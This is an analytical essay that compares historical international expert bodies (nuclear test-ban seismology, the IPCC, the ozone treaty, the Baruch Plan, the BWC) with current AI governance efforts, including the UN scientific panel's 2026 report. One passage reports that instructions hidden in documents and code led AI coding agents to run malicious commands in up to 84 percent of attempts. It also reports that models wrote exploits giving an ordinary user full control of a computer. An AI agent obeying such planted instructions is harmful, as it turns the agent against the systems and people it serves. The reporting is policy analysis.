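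The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The West sent one team from four countries, while the East sent four delegations. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a Western account that the CIA later released, says that only the Soviet delegation contributed anything of substance on the Eastern side. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* notes that the three American delegates were an opponent of a ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman.

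The experts agreed to rely on sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris to detect explosions in the air and the oceans. The Soviet delegation gave way on two points. It had calculated from theory how far sound from an explosion would carry, but accepted much shorter ranges after Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests. It also agreed, after apparently waiting weeks for instructions, that aircraft could collect debris over a country's territory. The country's own aircraft would fly a route fixed in advance with foreign observers on board, so inspectors would get their samples without being free to look wherever they liked.

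Underground explosions were much harder to detect, because only seismic waves would reveal them. A bomb pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. Background noise can hide this first movement, so the experts wanted a clear reading from at least five stations.

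The number of stations depended on how small an explosion the system had to identify. American scientists calculated that about 650 would be needed to identify explosions of one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 stations and ten ships, which would identify 90 percent of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Both sides accepted a system based on his proposal. They estimated that between 20 and 100 events a year would remain unexplained and need an inspection.

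The West and the Soviet Union disagreed about who would order inspections. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The experts had stated their uncertainty as a percentage for a given size of explosion, a form negotiators could use, but their estimate for underground tests rested on a single test, Rainier.

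### The same data and two answers

The agreement began to break down within months. The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958, and in January 1959 it told the Soviet Union that the planned network would reach the 90 percent mark only at about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union refused to consider the new data until November, when scientists from both countries and Britain met again in Geneva.

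They disagreed about how strong a seismic signal an explosion produces. Barth gives the formula that each side fitted to the data:

United States: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The two formulas estimate seismic magnitude from the size of an explosion. They give nearly the same magnitude at 20 kilotons (4.95 and 5.07), but differ more at one kiloton (3.65 and 4.2). Because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, that difference greatly changes the estimated number of earthquakes stronger than a one-kiloton test. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year, while the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000.

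Part of the gap arose because the two sides used different data. Layers deep in the Earth bend seismic waves away from a "shadow zone" roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from their source. The Soviet scientists left out readings from this zone, which raised the average magnitude, while the Americans kept them. Scientists often exclude readings they know are distorted, but they also distrust colleagues who drop inconvenient ones.

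The Americans also presented a theory that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity would weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. The meeting ended with a list of agreed technical improvements and three separate national statements.

Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. Yet the American scientists disagreed among themselves about whether a nuclear test ban was desirable, and the physicist Hans Bethe, who supported one, defended the cavity theory that made it harder to achieve. Barth found no instruction for the Americans to disagree with their Soviet colleagues, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. When data are scarce, several interpretations are reasonable, and experts may settle on the one that suits their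 country without their government ordering them to.

Later data supported neither formula. By 1981, the accepted relation for the Nevada test site put a one-kiloton explosion at magnitude 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two formulas' predictions. At the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, the figure was 4.45, higher than even the Soviet scientists had estimated. (The magnitude scales are not perfectly comparable.) The strength of the signal depended on the local rock, and in 1959 neither side had data from a nuclear explosion at the Soviet site.

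The American forecasts were much too pessimistic. The Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could tell apart from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the true number was known to be about zero.

In the diplomatic talks, meanwhile, the United States asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and came down to between 8 and 10, while the Soviet Union never offered more than 3. In 1963 they settled for a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side would check with its own instruments. Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

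Richards and Zavales argue that seismology's poor reputation helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests, although by the late 1960s its methods were as good as the United States had demanded in 1963. Better seismology might still not have been enough, because the Soviet Union regarded inspections as a cover for spying and the American military supported the 1963 treaty on condition that extensive underground testing continued.

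The failed talks still improved the science. The US government increased its spending on seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s and built a worldwide network of about 125 standardized stations. The dispute had shown which measurements were missing, and the military was willing to pay for them because it wanted to monitor foreign nuclear tests.

### Two decades of shared trials

Experts met again several times up to 1973. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left the last meeting convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. Sweden and others pressed for a permanent group, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. Experts from 27 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, took part in its early work, though the Soviet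 Union missed the first session. A Chinese expert was attending by 1986.

The group had the narrow task of designing an international system for monitoring seismic events. It did not negotiate a treaty or judge whether anyone had broken one. Dahlman (2013), who chaired the group from 1983, writes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear* that governments could join without committing themselves to negotiations. The group met for four weeks a year and had only two chairmen in twenty years.

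The group divided the data into two levels. Each station would routinely report a few measurements, such as a wave's arrival time and strength. It would send the full recording only if someone asked about a particular event. The routine reports suited the telex lines of the 1970s, which could not carry much more. In 1986 the Soviet Union itself proposed exchanging full recordings.

Three large trials tested the design:

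| Trial | Who took part | What the group tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Routine measurements, sent mainly over the weather services' network to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1991 | A similar number | Full recordings as well, with faster links and a fourth centre in Canberra |
| 1995 to 2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Continuous digital data, sent to a single centre near Washington |

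The group used trials to answer questions that delegates could have debated for years. According to its report to the Conference on Disarmament, the 1984 trial was the first to make regular use of the weather services' network, for which the group had to work out procedures. After the second trial, the group replaced the four centres with one and divided the stations into primary stations, which would transmit all the time, and auxiliary stations, which would supply data on request. The last trial was fully running on 1 January 1995, according to NORSAR, Norway's seismic research institute. Diplomats were negotiating the treaty at the time, so they could adopt a system that already existed.

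The seismic stations mostly recorded earthquakes, so a country could show that its instruments worked and check everyone else's results without revealing anything about its weapons.

The trials prepared for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but did not bring it about. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna) describes a political opening after the Cold War that allowed governments to negotiate from 1994 to 1996. The General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. They had not all done so by November 2021, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

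The monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Its secretariat distributes the data, but each government decides for itself whether an explosion broke the treaty. This avoids part of the 1959 problem, because scientists can agree on a measurement without first agreeing on whether to accuse a country of a violation.

Dahlman, Console and Ringdal all belonged to the group, so their praise for it is not independent. The quality of the seismology is easier to check. After the Cold War ended, researchers compared the Norwegian station's recordings with American and Soviet test records and found that the station had registered every test, according to a book note by PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Brazil and Norway have since proposed a similar group on verifying nuclear disarmament. VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts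 on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* reports that this group would develop methods without designing a particular system.

The joint tests by government AI institutes resemble the early seismic trials because both concentrate on methods. The closest AI equivalent to an earthquake would be an open-weight model, which every country can test without asking a rival for access. American and Chinese institutes could run the same tests on such a model and find out why their scores differ. But developers can withhold their models, whereas seismic waves cross borders without permission. AI models also change, while earthquakes behaved the same way in 1996 as in 1976. If an AI group took twenty years to perfect its methods, the models they were designed for would no longer be in use.

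### The climate panel

Two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. It does no research of its own. Governments agree on a report's outline and nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists chooses among the nominees. Experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The 2021 report on the physical science received about 78,000 comments, and its authors had to respond to all of them.

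Government delegates then meet to approve a short summary line by line. They decide by consensus, so any country can delay a sentence. Scientists who wrote the full report attend and can reject wording that contradicts it. The governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing it.

Requiring every government to approve a summary makes it hard for a government to dismiss the findings later, because its own delegates approved them. It also makes false claims hard to insert, but it does much less to stop governments from removing true ones. In 2014, governments removed from the summary of an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the full report kept the material. *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries* (2014), by Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi, who had worked on the report, describes the dispute. A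 summary of dual-use AI that needed every government's approval might likewise lose the findings that name a country's models.

The panel's confidence language answers two questions separately. Confidence, from very low to very high, depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Likelihood is a probability, for which authors use fixed terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
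| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

The 2021 report estimates how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The best estimate is 3°C, and the "very likely" range is 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence). "Very likely" means there is at least a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies in the range. The two confidence levels mean that the evidence against a figure below 2°C is stronger than the evidence against one above 5°C. A government worried mainly about the worst case could not have learned this from the range alone.

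Many readers misunderstand the IPCC's probability terms. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found that people in 24 countries took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Printing the numbers beside the words helped, and an AI assessment could easily do the same.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives a probability for a finding only if the evidence supports one, and otherwise states only its confidence. A similar panel for AI would have more trouble estimating probabilities, so it would have to state only its confidence in many findings about future AI. A rating of "low confidence" would still be useful to a government that had mistaken a guess for a forecast, as long as the government did not read it as "low risk".

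The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in 1990, helped prepare the 1992 climate convention. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Governments repeatedly approved the same description of the problem without agreeing on who should pay to solve it.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, although scientists had not yet proved that the gases caused the ozone hole over Antarctica.

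The members of the Montreal Protocol expected to learn more, so they arranged for assessments at least every four years. One panel studies the ozone layer, another studies how more ultraviolet light would affect people and nature, and a third studies whether substitutes work and what they cost. The third panel includes engineers from companies that make or use ozone-depleting chemicals. They have technical knowledge that officials lack, but some of their employers have a financial stake in the panel's findings.

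The members can respond to new evidence through the adjustment procedure. A country proposes a tighter limit on a chemical that the treaty already controls, and the secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before a meeting. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the limit by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other members. The new limit normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice. It binds every member, even those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

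The members of the Montreal Protocol soon used its adjustment procedure. In 1990 they turned the 50 percent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. The procedure does not cover chemicals that are new to the treaty, so the members had to pass an amendment in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate. An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

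Air samples show whether the Montreal Protocol is working. *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that emissions of the banned gas had risen after 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Air sampling revealed the cheating without factory inspections, but it took several years.

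States could use an adjustment procedure for a numerical limit on AI, such as the size of training runs, so that they would not have to ratify a new treaty each time models improve. The leading states might refuse to let others outvote them. The original Montreal Protocol addressed this problem by requiring that a majority also represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals. A similar rule for AI could use computing power instead of consumption, although it would give the United States and China great influence over their own limits.

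Cooperation on CFCs was also easier than it is on AI because companies could sell substitutes, and some of the largest producers came to support the Montreal Protocol. An AI developer has no harmless substitute for a model whose dangerous skills are the ones customers pay for.

### The plan of 1946

Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations in June 1946 that came from a report by a committee of American officials and scientists. The committee did not believe that inspectors could police national nuclear plants, because the same plant could serve peaceful and military purposes. It proposed that an international authority own or run every dangerous activity, beginning with uranium mining. Anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose.

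That autumn, a scientific committee of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission reported that it saw no scientific reason why effective control should be impossible. The politicians still disagreed about what should happen first. The United States would give up its bombs only after the authority was working, while the Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs before that. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. In December the commission approved the main principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

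According to Hatz's summary, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) attributes the erosion of support for the plan to the emerging Cold War, governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvres. Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on the Soviet fear of permanent American dominance. All these causes were present at once, so a single failure cannot show which mattered most.

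Zaidi and Dafoe point out that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously discussed proposals that would normally have sounded naive. A shock caused by AI could make leaders similarly receptive, and a government that had already drafted a plan would be better placed to take advantage. Those earlier discussions still ended without an agreement, so getting leaders to take a proposal seriously is only a limited success.

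The other lesson is that secrecy can damage a government's own deliberations and the trust it needs from others. Secrecy may also achieve less than its supporters hope. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, with at best limited success (Grace 2015, as reported by Hatz). Ord (2022) concludes from Soviet spying on the bomb project that rivals in AI would stay close behind a secret project. If so, a laboratory that postponed its safety work until the last moment would have little time for it.

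### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, binds 189 countries but has no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). Whether the treaty bans a biological agent depends on the agent's purpose. A country may keep a deadly pathogen to develop a vaccine but not a weapon, so an inspector who found the pathogen in a freezer could not tell from that alone whether anyone had broken the rules.

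The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

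Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add verification. In 1992 and 1993, government experts examined 21 possible measures and concluded that combinations of them could be useful. Diplomats then negotiated a protocol that included visits to laboratories, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it would not detect cheating and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. These objections match the two sides of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detecting violations and protecting sensitive information.

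The Biological Weapons Convention now relies mostly on its members to share information voluntarily. They are supposed to report on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks every year, but many do not. In 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, whose subjects include compliance, verification and scientific advice. In December 2024 the group nearly agreed on a body for scientific review but did not reach consensus.

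Discussion of how science could strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) continued in 2026. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) reports that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, convened dialogues on topics ranging from expert advice to practical tools. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (NTI, 2026) describes the speed of scientific change as a "defining test" for the treaty. In November, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argued that new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materiel.

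Scientific advice should be easier to agree on than compliance, because reviewing new laboratory methods doesn't require accusing any member of a violation. But the treaty's consensus rule has so far let a few members hold up even modest steps. Members willing to go further could follow the seismologists' example and hold practice inspections at volunteer laboratories. They would learn how much inspectors can find out and how much confidential information inspections expose, without first agreeing on a protocol.

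### What analogies can prove

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. It examines each agreement's purpose, powers, governance and violations. Violations are also a useful test of the five cases. Air samples exposed the illegal CFCs within a few years, whereas the Soviet weapons programme stayed officially hidden for about two decades. The climate panel's reports impose no obligations that anyone could violate, so the panel can serve as a model for assessing AI but not for restraining it.

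Wasil and colleagues study existing arrangements and draw lessons about verification, incentives, enforcement, the balance of power and adapting to rapid change. Such cases are well suited to learning how institutions work, but they teach us little about why states so often fail to create them, so the comparison should also include the 1946 plan.

A more basic objection to the nuclear analogy is that the technologies differ. According to Hatz's review, critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI development and experts disagree about AI's risks. Hatz replies that the analogy can still be useful because it can provide concepts for describing a rivalry, help people avoid policies that failed before and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

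This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but the failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if what caused it is also present in AI. Fear of a rival's permanent lead is clearly present. The dispute over whether to destroy existing bombs before or after setting up controls has a weaker counterpart in AI, since nobody proposes that states hand over all their AI models.

Five cases are also too few to show why cooperation succeeded. Suppose the test ban, the climate panel and the ozone treaty count as successes and the other two cases as failures. Scientists could measure what mattered without entering anyone's secret facilities in all three successes and in neither failure. But an unrelated factor present in three of the five cases would match the outcomes just as perfectly one time in ten, and checking four such factors would give a 34 percent chance of at least one perfect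 match. Counting the climate panel and the test ban as successes is also debatable, because emissions have risen and the test ban lacks required ratifications.

These five cases are also not a random sample. People remember the ozone treaty because it worked and the Baruch Plan because so much was at stake, while expert groups that met for a few years and changed nothing are rarely written about. A fairer study would list every expert group that governments have set up on a dangerous technology since 1945. Researchers would record what each group could measure before looking up what its governments did.

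The evidence linking outside measurement to success includes a clear mechanism as well as the number of cases. Other countries' instruments could detect seismic waves and CFCs whether or not the government responsible wanted them to. Large computing clusters are similarly hard to hide, but copied models are not.

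## Scientific reports, summits and the United Nations dialogue

Two international groups of experts assess AI for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in 2023. The other is a 40-member panel that the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Both groups lack a measuring instrument comparable to a seismometer and mostly depend on what developers choose to publish.

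### The International AI Safety Report

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the governments attending asked for a scientific report on the most capable AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired the report since then. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report* (2024), came out in May of that year. Its 75 contributing experts included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the UN.

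These governments chose advisers, but Bengio and the other experts had full discretion over the text, so no ministry could strike out a sentence the way delegates can in the climate panel's summaries. The drawback is that a government does not endorse the findings by nominating an adviser, so it can ignore them without contradicting itself.

About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. The writers stopped gathering evidence on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors on hard tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, so Bengio added a note about it before publication. His team has since published short updates between the yearly editions, including one on new capabilities and one on safeguards in the autumn of 2025. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

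Where experts disagree, the report describes the competing views. The 2025 edition, for example, includes some experts who think it implausible that people will lose control of AI, some who think it likely, and others who see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so great. This is more informative than an average, which would hide the split. But the 2025 edition does not give the number of experts who hold each view, so a minister cannot tell whether half the field holds a view or only a handful of people do.

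### Four summits

The Bletchley meeting was the first in a series whose guest list and subject have both widened:

| Summit | Participants | Purpose | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, the EU, and selected companies and researchers | Severe risks from the most capable models | A joint declaration and the scientific report |
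| Seoul, May 2024 | A similar group | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Safety pledges by 16 companies, and plans for a network of government AI institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 100 countries | Investment, jobs and AI in the public interest | A declaration that the United States and Britain declined to sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A much larger public event, the first in a developing country | Access to AI and its use for development | A voluntary declaration that the United States and China both supported |
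| Geneva, 2027 (planned) | Switzerland will host | Up to the host | |

The early summits brought together the few governments and companies that could restrain the strongest models. Later hosts invited many more countries and gave more time to investment and access, which matter more to states without an AI industry. Both purposes are reasonable, but each host can change the agenda, and nobody is responsible for checking whether participants kept their promises from the previous summit. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls such venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and sees a need for more sustained processes.

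### Science in one body, politics in another

In September 2024 UN members committed to creating a scientific panel and a political dialogue on AI. The UN General Assembly set the rules for both in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The panel summarises existing research in one report a year, which should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. It can also write briefs on specific subjects, and it answers questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do, meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Safe and secure AI is one of seven topics the Assembly put on the Dialogue's agenda. The Dialogue's stated aims are to help AI contribute to the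 UN's development goals and to close digital divides.

Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, explained the separation at a press conference on 1 July 2026. He said that facts and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the facts. He cited the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries as an example, according to the United Nations transcript. When a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role.

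The panel has not kept strictly to that role. Its members write that action is needed on AI agents, that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a UN-based platform would be "one promising option" for talks between governments, developers and scientists. These may all be good advice, but the last would give more work to the UN, which created the panel, and that makes it easier for a hostile government to dismiss the science along with the suggestion.

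### Choosing forty experts

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General recommended the members and the General Assembly appointed them. He had to balance regions and sexes, could choose no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation, and could not choose UN employees. The members come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two each.

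Candidates had to disclose financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. The rules do not exclude people with ties to AI companies, and one of the Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud (Fudan University, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released*, 2026). People with such experience know things that academics do not, but readers need to know what interests they have. The resolution requires the UN to publish donations to the panel but does not require it to publish the members' disclosures.

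Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. UN staff help with drafting, but they answer to the panel on the content. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund. These arrangements are sensible protections against direct interference, but they protect less against the subtler pressure that affected the seismologists in 1959, who took their governments' side without any known order. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said that differences between nations were not the hardest part of the work and that members from every region had reached the same conclusions.

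The appointments were more controversial than the resolution. The United States requested a recorded vote. According to the United Nations, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to Newsday. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote.

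The vote did not keep American scientists off the panel. But the US government has the most direct authority over the leading developers, and an assessment it rejects is unlikely to influence it much. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters.

### What the panel found about dual-use AI

The panel first met in March 2026. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and the members wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half, Ressa said. They published it on 1 July.

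The report's most detailed discussion of dual-use AI concerns software flaws. Within a few weeks of testing, advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely by sending it two malformed packets. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. A model also used publicly known flaws in Linux to write reliable attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a computer.

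Engineers used the same skill for defence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a surge of 1,000 percent, although by its own figures the increase was at least 1,300 percent. On CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent must reproduce 1,507 known flaws, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 percent in a year. Developers gave only selected organisations access to the most capable of these models. The panel points out that companies set the risk thresholds for such decisions themselves and that nobody outside verifies them.

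The discussion cites an Anthropic announcement and Mozilla's account of its own work. This is better evidence than most company claims, because other engineers can examine the flaws once they are public and fixed. But the examples are all successes, so they do not show how often the models failed, how much human help they had, or whether attackers with less money could do the same.

The panel describes developers' ability to prevent misuse of closed models as "maximum but currently insufficient", and their ability to prevent misuse of open models, whose weights are published, as "almost none". It weighs this against the benefits of open models, which let countries keep sensitive data at home and adapt AI to their own languages.

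Attackers can target AI agents as well as use them as weapons. In one study, instructions that attackers hid in documents and code led AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts. A government that uses such agents to repair its systems could therefore give intruders a new way in.

The panel is much more cautious about biology. It finds that AI is lowering the expertise people need to develop and use engineered pathogens, but it regards the extent of this risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, as poorly understood. It does not estimate how many people can now do something they could not do before, which a government deciding whether to delay a model would most want to know.

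### How the panel marks uncertainty

Unlike the climate panel, the AI panel did not use confidence terms with fixed meanings. It warns that the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A reader could take "may" to mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. With fixed terms, the members would have had to choose between such readings or state that the evidence supports no probability.

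Some of the panel's ranges are wider than they look. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. After two years at the faster rate, AI could complete tasks about six times as long as at the slower rate.

The panel is more helpful where it lists subjects on which it cannot draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and economies, its environmental harm, and the malicious use of biology and chemistry by non-state actors. It also counted more than 40 kinds of instruments for governing AI, from laws to company pledges, and found little evidence about whether they work. This matters because the forums mostly produce such instruments.

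Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree will move towards the centre. She described them as the minimum that all members accept. The report's disclaimer sets a weaker standard, under which the content represents a broad consensus and no member has to endorse every point. Either way, agreement tends to filter out minority views. This does little harm when the question is how many people use chatbots, but a government preparing for a rare disaster needs to know what the most worried experts expect and why. The panel describes disagreements about the economy, where forecasts differ by a factor of ten, but gives no similar spread of opinion on severe security risks.

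The co-chairs' spoken remarks were sometimes more cautious than the panel's report. Bengio told journalists that progress in AI might stall within a month or speed up as AI takes over more AI research, and that governments should choose policies that would work in either case. He called self-improving AI "just one plausible scenario". The report's section on AI science describes a field moving towards agents that work in networks and "ultimately, self-improving systems", and mentions no alternative path.

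### The military exclusion

The ban on military subjects became stricter during the negotiations over resolution 79/325. In the UN General Assembly's second draft, "non-military domain" described only the earlier agreement that had promised the panel. The third draft applied the phrase to the resolution itself, which was to focus on civilian AI. The fourth draft, of July 2025, also applied it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do, and the final text kept that wording.

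The panel therefore left out military AI and autonomous weapons. It also treats malicious uses of chemistry and biology as outside its mandate where they are military, so it can study whether a model would help a terrorist grow a virus but not whether the model would help an army do so.

The exclusion leaves much of a technical assessment unaffected, because a model that finds flaws in a power grid's software finds the same flaws for a criminal, an engineer or a soldier. It matters when the panel estimates how much harm a model's capabilities will cause. A state has laboratories, trained staff and money that a lone attacker lacks, and it may have its own models without safeguards. A capability that adds little to the danger from amateurs could add a lot to the danger from a military programme. The panel also cannot ask whether a new cyber capability would tempt a government to strike first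 in a crisis. The absence of such risks from its reports is not evidence that they are low.

The exclusion may have made the panel easier for states with military AI programmes to accept. The General Assembly deals with military AI separately, and had adopted its *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) eight months earlier. This separation reflects the UN's division of labour more than it reflects the technology. The panel could partly remedy this by publishing its technical findings in a form that military experts could use, without discussing military use itself.

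### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, civil society groups and other organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts attendance at more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

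All UN members could take part. Organisations needed accreditation, and individuals could not attend purely on their own behalf, as Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* explains. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the meeting. The panel presented its report on the first day, and the rest of the programme combined government speeches with discussions on four themes. Giving each of the 163 delegations three minutes would have taken more than eight hours, so a meeting of this size leaves little time for states to question one another about a particular model or risk.

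UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He also asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify them, according to a speaker in a United Nations transcript. He repeated both requests to the Security Council in November.

The main powers differ over how much of this the UN should do. The United States had stated its objection to the panel in February. China voted for the panel but also hosted the signing of WAICO's founding agreement nine days after the Dialogue ended. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* treats the Dialogue as one of several meetings that exposed the differences between the two countries. Fudan University's commentary, which is academic rather than official, shows what Chinese supporters value in the UN process. It praises the panel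 for placing developing countries at the centre of AI governance and for recognising Chinese open models, and it calls for independent evaluations and a unified channel for reporting incidents.

The European Union called the Dialogue a milestone, and its members had supported the panel. But in November the EU joined the United States in objecting to the General Assembly draft on the UN's role in civilian AI. The EU seems to want the UN to host the discussion without giving it much more authority.

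Developing countries mostly asked for the means to use and shape AI. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Bengio recalled that when the scientific panel's co-chairs met the General Assembly in June, members asked many questions about the concentration of power and their own sovereignty. These states also have reason to care about dangerous capabilities, because the panel finds poorer countries especially vulnerable to misuse. But the Dialogue can discuss money and computing power without AI developers' cooperation.

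According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups wanted the co-chairs' summary to set more explicit limits, including red lines against lethal uses of AI and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The first red line conflicts with the ban on military subjects, and the second does so whenever the threat comes from an army.

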